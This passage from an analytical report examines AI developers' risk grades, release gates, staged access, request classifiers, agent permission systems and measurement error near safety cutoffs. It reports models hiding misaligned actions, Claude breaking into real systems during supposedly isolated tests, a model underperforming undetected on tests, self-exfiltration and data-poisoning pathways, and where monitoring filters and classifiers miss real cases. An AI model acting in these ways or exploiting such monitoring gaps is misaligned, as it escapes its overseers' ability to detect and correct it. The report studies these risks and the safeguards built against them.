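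The same report discloses a fault that weakens this evidence. Anthropic's training is supposed to reward a model only for its results, because a model rewarded for its chain of thought may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The chain of thought leaked into the reward in about 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the later Mythos 5. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

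The claim that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe also depends on monitoring. A model would have to misbehave repeatedly to do serious damage inside the company, and Anthropic argues that the monitors would catch it at least once. An automated system flags suspicious behaviour, a second stage removes false alarms, and researchers read roughly 50 of the remaining cases each week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also removed most of the real cases. Monitoring would still catch repeated misbehaviour if those losses are random, but not if the second stage consistently discards a certain kind of misbehaviour.

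Finally, Anthropic has to claim that it has considered the right threats. It examines eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that poisons its successors' training data and one that copies itself out of the company. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* identifies a gap in this kind of analysis. An AI could start out mostly benign, pass its tests and then develop dangerous motivations that spread while people are using it. Even well-run tests before deployment would not measure that risk. A numerical model has the same weakness, since it gives no probability to scenarios it omits.

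### Why two grades rose

Anthropic does not strictly define "low" or "very low", as thezvi points out. Its February report comes closest, with two examples for misalignment. Anthropic would consider a catastrophic contribution from its models "very unlikely" if the models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. It would consider one "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. These examples help, but many situations fall between them, and Anthropic has been moving from the first toward the second. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

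In February, Anthropic graded the risk from misalignment as "very low but not negligible". In April, it reported that early versions of Mythos Preview had been willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. Anthropic kept the grade at "very low" but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. In August, it raised the grade to "low".

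Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Claude had broken into real systems three times during tests that Anthropic had believed were isolated from the internet. The company discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. The incidents were not among the eight pathways, and Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". It chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

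That was a sensible response, because a company that discovers it missed something serious should trust its other conclusions less, even if it can't say which of them is wrong. But it also shows that the grade is only loosely tied to the argument. Anthropic kept the same grade in April when the evidence got worse, then changed it in August even though it said the argument could have supported the old one.

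Thezvi doubts that "very low" was ever a possible grade. The August report separately gives a grade of "low" to the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, for example by tampering with its training data, and a total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic would presumably answer that "very low" covers only misalignment that arises by accident. That would make the two grades consistent, but a reader who wants to know the total risk from misaligned models would have to combine them, and Anthropic gives no rule for doing so.

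The grade for known biological and chemical weapons rose for a more concrete reason. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers to block requests that could help someone make such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later found a gap in this coverage. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover contractors who chatted with the models to provide feedback for training, because their traffic carried an internal-use label that exempted it. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models during those eleven months.

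Anthropic did not conclude that any of them had tried to build a weapon. Its main concern was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. It retroactively raised its February risk grade from "very low" to "low", so the February report had given readers too favourable a grade on a safeguard that the company thought was working.

Both grades rose for reasons other than a model crossing a new capability threshold. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the higher threshold for new weapons, and it did not yet think that AI had doubled the pace of its research. A gate based only on capability would have produced the same result before and after the company found the missing classifiers. The clearest advantage of a graded estimate over such a gate is that it can reflect a broken safeguard, an accident or a loss of confidence.

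However, the higher grades did not lead to any predetermined consequence. Anthropic fixed particular faults, but Axios reports that it was not slowing development broadly. It concluded in August, as it had in February, that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks. Both grades could well be compatible with that conclusion, but an outsider still cannot tell whether a grade of "medium" would have changed it.

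### Who can check a grade

Critics have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's risk grades but rejected its reasons for them. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was "very low", but found the evidence in the report inadequate. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

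Mahajan came to a similar view of the biological and chemical section of the system card released with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on almost every automated test, and Anthropic had not had time to run studies with human participants. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, partly because an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan accepted the conclusion but called the reasoning "deeply flawed".

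These critics may know more than Anthropic wrote down. But their agreement means less than it seems, because a word as broad as "low" is easy to agree with. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 100 per decade and another 1 in 10,000, and neither would notice the disagreement. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing a numerical range for each word. The ranges would be wide and some would be wrong, but readers could find out whether they disagreed and check whether the company used the words consistently across reports.

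A reader also depends on the company to be candid. Anthropic's record on this is fairly good. Thezvi, who disputes many of the August report's arguments, notes that the company disclosed several of its most embarrassing failures when it had no obligation to. The policy also gives some support to candour inside the company by letting employees who see the full report complain anonymously if they think the company has broken its policy. But honesty doesn't help with faults the authors haven't found. Everyone who read the February report could have been honest and careful and still missed the contractors' unfiltered chats.

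The same difficulty arose with the break-ins. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic which periods, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar thought Anthropic had not fully answered. Without access to the records, neither Congress nor the public could find the answers independently.

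The main remedy in Anthropic's policy is external review. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic and have reasons to be candid. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and since April 2026 it has been able to request a review itself. In a full review, the reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly on the Risk Report's evidence, reasoning and omissions. Anthropic may not restrict what they publish, except to protect confidential information. It has to arrange a full review only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the AI research threshold.

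The review of the August misalignment section was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers, who work at METR, did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. That is reassuring about this case, but readers would not know about a review that a company had vetoed. The reviewers expected different terms for future work.

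A review of this kind can test whether the argument supports the grade. It can also lead to a better argument. METR (2026), for example, reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic sent in March, and expected the public text to change accordingly. Reviewers who see only the report are much less likely to discover that a classifier is switched off. They would need system records and permission to look for problems the company has not mentioned.

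Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August misalignment assessment, and published the review. Claude pointed out that developers who know which behaviours they will measure may end up training models to do well on those measures. But a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment, so a favourable review from Claude would be only weak evidence that the assessment was sound.

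METR has also tried writing the risk estimate itself. Its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the misalignment risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outside author can apply the same standard to all four companies, which their own reports cannot do while each company chooses its own wording. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, but it still needed the companies to take part.

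## When one cutoff is enough and when several responses do better

Once executives have a risk estimate, from METR or their own staff, they still have to decide how much risk is too much. If they can only release the model or withhold it, and can say how bad each kind of mistake would be, a single cutoff is the best rule.

### The best cutoff for two actions

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs L, the harm it does, and that withholding a safe one costs B, the benefits people miss. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of pL, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The company should withhold the model when

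pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the cutoff is 1%. At a probability of 3%, the expected loss is 2.97B from releasing and 0.97B from withholding, so the company should withhold. At 0.2%, the expected loss is about 0.2B from releasing and almost B from withholding, so it should release.

A more detailed estimate would not improve this decision. An executive who knew only that the probability was above 1% would make the same choice as one who knew it was 3%. The cutoff releases a model at 0.9% and withholds one at 1.1%, but a wrong choice matters little there because the two options are almost equally good. At 1.1%, releasing the model is worse than withholding it by only 0.1B, compared with 9B at 10%.

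If p is uncertain, the company should compare the average of p, not the median, with the cutoff, because the expected loss rises in proportion to p. In the earlier calculation for new biological and chemical weapons, the median was 1 in 1,000, but the average was 1 in 190 if the errors at each stage were correlated. With a cutoff of 1 in 500, a company would release the model based on the median but withhold it based on the average.

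Choosing L and B is the hard part. If releasing a dangerous model is 999 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the cutoff drops from 1% to 0.1%, and nobody can measure the ratio that precisely. The company also has to decide whose losses to count. If it counts only damage to its own business, it will set the cutoff much too high for everyone else.

### Cutting the wrong quantity

The hypothetical developer with a cutoff of 60 biology tasks bases its decision on a test score instead of a probability. That would be harmless if the score were its only evidence and a higher score always meant more danger. Each score would then correspond to a probability, and the developer could set the cutoff at the score that corresponds to 1%.

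But the developer usually knows more than the score. Suppose two models both solve 55 tasks. The first has safeguards that held up well in testing, and the developer thinks there is a 0.5% chance that releasing it would be dangerous. The second has weaker safeguards, and the chance is 2%. Both models pass a gate based on the score, even though releasing the second has about twice the expected loss of withholding it.

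Separate cutoffs for several tests can waste evidence in the same way. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous before testing and then narrowly passes three tests. If a narrow pass is three times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones, any one of these results raises the probability to about 0.6%, which is under the line, so three separate gates would let the model through. But if the tests' errors are unrelated, the three results together multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to about 5%.

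Requiring a pass on every test can also block a model that should be released. Suppose a model fails one of three tests, and that failure is ten times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. The failure alone would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.2% to 2%. If the other two results are each five times as common among safe models, the probability after all three tests is 0.08%. The developer would still withhold the model because of the one failure.

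A single cutoff also works badly when a company makes decisions with different stakes. If L is 9B for a closely supervised group of users, the cutoff for that group should be 10%. If L is 999B for a model that will control part of a power grid, the cutoff should be 0.1%. A company that used 1% for both would deny the supervised group a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, and would let a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous control part of the grid.

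Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem called dichotomising, which means turning a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" or "low" before analysing it. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, warn that splitting the data at the median weakens a study as much as throwing away a third of its data. Splitting also makes patients just either side of the cutoff look very different when they are nearly the same, and it hides any curve in the relationship between the measurement and the outcome. In one model of liver disease, keeping a blood measurement continuous explained 31% more of the variability than splitting it at the median.

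A cutoff loses more information the further it is from the average, according to *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*. This matters for AI because a safety cutoff is usually meant to catch unusually capable models. If scores are normally distributed, a cutoff that only the top tenth of models cross would lose about two-thirds of the information. Altman and Royston note that dividing scores into four or five groups may lose quite little. For a normally distributed score with well-placed cutoffs, the loss is about 12% with four groups and 8% with five.

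These figures describe what researchers lose when they look for a relationship, so they don't show that a company should avoid yes-or-no decisions. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* distinguishes between doctors, who need categories to decide on treatment, and statisticians, who don't need them for analysis. An AI developer should keep the original scores and apply the cutoff at the end. If the cutoff is 60 tasks and four successive models solve 12, 25, 41 and 55, the next one will probably cross it, but a company that recorded only four passes would have no warning.

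Simple cutoffs can also make sense when the outcome is rare. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues that a detailed model may be unstable when fitted to few outcomes, and that cutoffs chosen beforehand from clinical reasoning can be a reasonable compromise. AI developers have far fewer outcomes to learn from, which may justify a simple rule for the decision but gives them no reason to discard the scores.

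If a company uses a cutoff, it should choose the number before it sees the results. Altman and Royston say researchers should never try several cutoffs and keep the one that gives the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups above and below the cutoff.

### Adding a limited release

A company may do better with a third option, such as releasing the model to a limited group. Suppose a limited release would cause 10% of the harm of a full release if the model is dangerous and lose 30% of the benefits if it is safe. Its expected loss is then 0.1pL + 0.3(1 − p)B. With L still at 99B, the options compare as follows.

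| Probability that the model is dangerous | Cost of full release | Cost of limited release | Cost of withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10B | 0.31B | 1.00B | Full release |
| 1% | 0.99B | 0.40B | 0.99B | Limited release |
| 5% | 4.95B | 0.78B | 0.95B | Limited release |
| 10% | 9.90B | 1.26B | 0.90B | Withholding |

The company should switch from full to limited release when the costs of those two options are equal:

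pL = 0.1pL + 0.3(1 − p)B, which gives p ≈ 0.34%

It should switch from limited release to withholding when

0.1pL + 0.3(1 − p)B = (1 − p)B, which gives p ≈ 6.6%

Once limited release is an option, the old 1% cutoff no longer applies. Full release and withholding are equally good at 1%, but limited release is better than either, with an expected loss 60% lower. A company that kept its 1% gate would release some models too widely and withhold others unnecessarily.

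A graded estimate is more useful when a company has three options than when it has two. To choose between release and withholding at a 1% cutoff, the company only needs to know whether the probability is above 1%. With a third option, it also needs to know whether the probability is nearer 2% or 20%.

A limited release can also be useless. If it carries a share *a* of the harm and loses a share *b* of the benefits, it is the best option at some probability only when *a* + *b* is less than 1. Otherwise the company could do at least as well by choosing at random between full release and withholding. For example, giving the model to a random tenth of the public might carry 10% of the harm but would lose 90% of the benefits, so it would never be better than both full release and withholding. To be useful, a limited release has to go to people who would benefit from the model much more than most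 or are much less likely to misuse it.

### Choosing who gets the model

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This ability would have been highly valuable to attackers, but it was also valuable to people who could fix the flaws, so Anthropic looked for such people when it released the model in April 2026. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

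A limited release can lower L as well as avoid part of it, because each flaw that defenders fix makes a later general release less dangerous. The calculation above leaves out this benefit, which depends on defenders fixing the flaws faster than other developers produce similar models.

In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low and said that its decision against general release "does not stem from" the requirements of its catastrophic risk policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company restricted the model because of what it had learned about the model's hacking ability. This was probably a good decision, but it came from executives' judgement about a danger that the policy did not cover well enough to require the restriction.

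The company had also staged the model's use by its own staff. For the first time, it spent 24 hours testing an early version for misalignment before letting employees use it widely, because it worried the model might damage internal systems. Internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the company publicly announced the partners' release.

Limiting access causes problems beyond denying other users the benefits. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Every company left out had to defend itself without a tool that some of its competitors had. On June 2, Anthropic opened the programme to 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Wider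 access is fairer but creates more opportunities for theft and for careless mistakes by insiders.

Before a wider release, a staged release can show how useful a model is and how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate work. It is less good at showing how criminals would use the model, because the company has deliberately chosen users who are unlikely to be criminals. Six months without incident among vetted security teams would be little evidence of what would happen in the first week of public access. Anthropic planned another kind of stage that avoids some of this problem. It would first try its new cyber safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, where mistakes would matter less.

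### Choosing which requests to answer

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, and the public got Claude Fable 5. A weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place when classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

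This lets the company decide for each request instead of for the whole model. Someone who wants help with a tax return gets the full model, someone who asks about a virus gets the weaker one, and neither has to wait for the company to decide whether the whole model is safe. Because the person who asked about the virus still gets an answer, a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused outright. In the terms used above, B is smaller for each blocked request, so it makes sense to block requests at a lower probability of harm.

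One week earlier, Anthropic had said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. It wanted them to be both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards were strong but deliberately imprecise, so the company seems to have decided, reasonably, that it could do without precision for now.

The imprecision was most obvious in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. False alarms were bound to be common, since if the cutoff is a 1% chance of harm, a request just above it is harmless 99 times out of 100. For a possible biological weapon, the right cutoff may be far lower.

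An average can hide how unevenly refusals affect users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which the company Vals AI first let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable refused, then counted those refusals as failures. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. For most users, "fewer than 5% of sessions" was a minor inconvenience, but a biologist could lose most of what made the model worth using.

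In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. This cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%, though professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to it. The next month, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new public version could look for software vulnerabilities but still could not write exploits for them. This change and more precise classifiers reduced cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, by about 60%. By dividing cybersecurity work more finely, Anthropic could allow part of it without deciding that all of it was safe.

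This approach depends on being able to tell people or requests apart. On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass one of Fable's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable did not return until July 1.

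Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do everything the Amazon report described, so the response was probably out of proportion to the danger. The company has since proposed a graded severity score for such reports. The score would depend on how much dangerous ability the method unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the method. For the most severe cases, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. This score could prevent another suspension over a minor problem, but only if the government also used it.

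### Different cutoffs for different users

By October, Anthropic had replaced its single list of trusted organisations with three levels of access for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets stricter conditions for more dangerous work.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
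| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The cutoff formula helps explain this arrangement. Suppose 2% of public requests for an exploit come from people who mean harm, but only 0.05% of requests from vetted testing firms do. If L is 99B, the cutoff is 1%, so the company should refuse the public and help the firms. If the exploit is for a power grid and L is 9,999B, the cutoff drops to 0.01%, and the company needs more evidence about even a vetted testing firm before helping it.

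Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. These bans are simple gates inside a graded system. They block very little legitimate work, because a legitimate security team almost never needs to do these things.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described a default model for everyone, a version with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a more permissive model for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the default model, so the levels differed in what the company let people do with roughly the same abilities.

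### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, changing files and using other software. Releasing it takes one decision, but someone or something also has to decide whether to permit each of its actions. The usual options are to allow the action, ask a person or block it.

Suppose a harmful action does $1,000 of damage, blocking a harmless one wastes $1 of work, and asking a person to decide costs 10 cents. If the person always judged correctly, the best rule would be to allow actions with less than a 0.01% chance of being harmful, ask about those between 0.01% and 90%, and block the rest. Asking would be best across almost the whole range because it costs only 10 cents and prevents every harmful action the person sees.

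Real people are much worse at this. Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran commands or changed files, and they approved 97% of the requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

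At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking is the best option in the example only when the chance of harm is between about 0.07% and 0.10%. Below that range it is better to allow the action, and above it, to block it. At a catch rate of 5%, asking is never the best option, because it prevents too little harm to justify the 10-cent cost of the interruption.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone who could lose a real database. But this doesn't easily explain the decline during each session, since they had the same amount at stake throughout. A company that relies on human approval should count how many requests each person receives, because too many can make approval almost worthless.

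Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of these requests with automated checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can immediately read and search files and make edits inside the user's project, which the user can later review and undo. Most other actions go to a classifier. Organisations can also set fixed rules that block certain actions or always require the user's approval for them, and these rules apply before the classifier decides.

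The classifier has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage uses reasoning to check whatever the filter flagged. If the slower stage also classifies the action as dangerous, Claude receives the reason and usually tries a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. This reserves human attention for sessions where something may be wrong, and a false alarm causes little disruption because Claude can often continue without help.

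### How rare harm produces false alarms

Anthropic reported at launch that the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the slower stage added, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. The miss rates come from just 52 real cases, so they could be quite far off.

Because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. The table shows how the full system would handle one million actions if harmful actions were more or less common.

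| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because it depends almost entirely on the number of harmless actions, but the share of alarms that are real does change. If 100 actions in a million are harmful, about 49 of every 50 alarms are false, even though the classifier catches 83% of the harmful actions. A person who had to answer every alarm would soon learn to dismiss them. To make half the alarms real without catching fewer harmful actions, Anthropic would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.008%, roughly one-fiftieth of its level at launch.

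The base rate also affects whether the slower stage is worth using. With 100 harmful actions per million, it prevents about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about 10 more harmful actions. At the costs assumed earlier, it saves $81,000 and allows about $10,000 of extra damage, so Anthropic should use it. With 1,000 harmful actions per million, it saves about the same amount but allows $104,000 of extra damage, so the fast filter alone would be better, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both cases. An organisation whose agents often attempt harmful actions, or whose systems are expensive to repair, should accept many more false alarms than one that uses agents for routine work.

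Anthropic improved the system during 2026 and began making it the default for individual and team users in August. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped. Asking the testers about every command as well would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

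This is strong evidence that auto mode is better than tired or inattentive human approvers at catching obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate with the result, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, said about 10% of its sessions included a block. This suggests the system wasn't blocking everything, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

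Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in users and tasks may explain some of the gap.

The miss rate also depends heavily on which actions testers choose. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the launch version, used tasks that deliberately left unclear how much the user had authorised, and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. Anthropic had already found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily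 agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, rather than rely on the classifier to judge whether the user consented. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The formula supports a fixed rule like this when a mistake would be very harmful and legitimate requests are rare.

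Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study doesn't contradict this advice, since it measured people who had to approve a long series of mostly routine commands. When Claude Code instead presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may be over the design rather than a danger, but the users are at least reading the plans.

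## Measurement error near a cutoff, safety margins and the burden of proof

Anthropic's early estimate that auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions came from 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. This kind of error matters for a release gate when a result falls near the cutoff, because a difference of a few points can change the decision.

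### How far a score can miss

The hypothetical developer's model solved 55 of 100 biology tasks, and the policy allowed release for any score below 60. Suppose the tasks are independent and are a random sample of all the tasks the developer cares about. The model's true success rate is the share it would solve if the supply of such tasks were endless. The usual 95% confidence interval for that rate is

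0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.55 ± 0.10

or about 45% to 65%. Intervals calculated this way include the true rate about 95% of the time. This one also includes the cutoff, so the score doesn't show which side of the line the model is on. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would still score 55 or lower 18% of the time.

A model whose true rate is above the cutoff can pass by luck. Suppose a model must score below 60% to pass and its true rate is 62%. On a 100-task test, it will pass about 30% of the time. With 400 tasks, it will still pass about 19% of the time, because four times as many tasks only halve the width of the confidence interval.

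The developer can also lower the maximum score it accepts. To limit false passes to 5% for a model whose true score is exactly 60%, it can release only models that score 51 or less out of 100. With 400 tasks, it can accept scores up to 223, or about 56%.

| True success rate | Chance of passing if the limit is 59 of 100 | If the limit is 51 of 100 | If the limit is 223 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Over 99% | 90% | Over 99% |
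| 50% | 97% | 62% | 99% |
| 55% | 82% | 24% | 64% |
| 60% | 46% | 4% | 5% |
| 62% | 30% | 2% | Under 1% |

When the test is short, the stricter limit holds back 76% of models with a true rate of 55%, even though all of them are under the line. A 400-task test gives roughly the same protection against false passes but holds back only 36% of those models. A company that has to prove its model is under the line therefore has a good reason to pay for better tests.

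The 5% is the chance that a model exactly on the line will pass. The share of passing models that are over the line is a different quantity, which depends on the mix of models the developer tests. If half of the tested models had a true rate of 62% and half had 50%, about 24% of those that passed under the original rule would be over the line, compared with 3% under the stricter one. These figures assume that the developer tests each model once. Repeating the test until a model passes would produce many more false passes.

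Tests of safeguards often find no failures, and these results need a different calculation. If each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%.

A success rate of 1% may not be very reassuring, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also copy whatever has worked for someone else instead of choosing methods at random, so 300 failures by testers provide little evidence about a method the testers never tried.

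### Errors that more tasks do not cure

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. Suppose the model could solve 65% of the tasks with good prompts and software tools, but solves only 55% with the testers' simple prompts. If they gave it 4,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to between 53.5% and 56.5%, and the developer would wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that the model was under the line.

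The gap between what a model does in a test and what it could do is called an elicitation gap. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy, in 2023, that nobody could put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test it could pass, so Anthropic often tests versions without that training. Even those versions can score too low. In one long virology test of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic found that the final versions, with safety training, did better than the versions without it.

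Whether a model passes also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because the company thought a 10% success rate could probably be improved a lot. This is a sensible precaution, but a cutoff of 50% or 60% is ambiguous unless the developer also specifies the number of attempts.

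Tasks can also be too similar. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of 20 groups of five, and each group relies on one laboratory technique. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tasks provide only as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval around 55% widens to roughly 38% to 72%. To narrow it much, the developer would need to test more techniques, because even a thousand tasks in each of the same 20 groups would provide only as much information as about 40 independent tasks.

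A test stops helping with release decisions once every new model scores above its cutoff. Anthropic used a virology test with a cutoff of 22.1%, the average score of human experts. An earlier model had already passed that cutoff by the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.

Lengthening a test would not help if the model recognised it and deliberately did badly. OpenAI's testers found that Astra could underperform undetected when they instructed it to. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a more capable, misaligned model might conceal its abilities.

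Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out, and a novice may not be able to use an answer that would help an expert. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only tests that people could complete on a computer. Ten people without a science or technical background took written tests, and 47 people with such a background and programming experience took the coding tests. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but did worse than the AI alone. The result could therefore overstate how much the AI would help in a real laboratory and understate how much it could help a more skilful user.

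### Guard bands

Engineers have a standard way of dealing with measurement error when they check whether a product meets its specification. They leave a gap, called a guard band, between the specified limit and the measurement they will accept:

acceptance limit = specified limit − guard band

Suppose a metal shaft must be no more than 10.00 mm wide, and the gauge is accurate to within 0.02 mm. An inspector who accepts only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less will rarely pass one that is too wide, but will reject some that are within the limit.

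The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. Under a common rule in engineering, measurement uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove a claim. A supplier needs a measurement of 9.98 mm or less to prove that the shaft meets the specification, and a buyer needs one above 10.02 mm to prove that it doesn't. If the gauge reads 10.01 mm, neither can prove their claim, so the outcome depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

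In the biology example, lowering the highest accepted score from 59 to 51 creates a guard band below the cutoff. Showing with similar confidence that a model is above the cutoff would require a score of at least 69. Scores from 52 to 68, including the hypothetical model's 55, don't establish which side of the cutoff a model is on. With 400 tasks, this undecided range would shrink to between 56% and 64%. Similarly, an estimate of 1.97 against a cutoff of 2 isn't enough to decide a pass or fail without an error range and a rule about who has to prove what.

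Anthropic used an explicit undecided range in two long virology tests for Opus 4. A score under 50% would help rule out a dangerous capability, a score over 80% would indicate that the model had it, and anything between would require more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one test and 72% on the other. The less capable Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%.

Anthropic correctly concluded from these results that Sonnet 4 remained below the level that would rule the capability in, but the company was trying to rule it out. Both scores were in the undecided range, so the decision to release Sonnet 4 with ordinary safeguards had to depend on other evidence, such as the opinion of outside experts who had tried to get dangerous help from the model.

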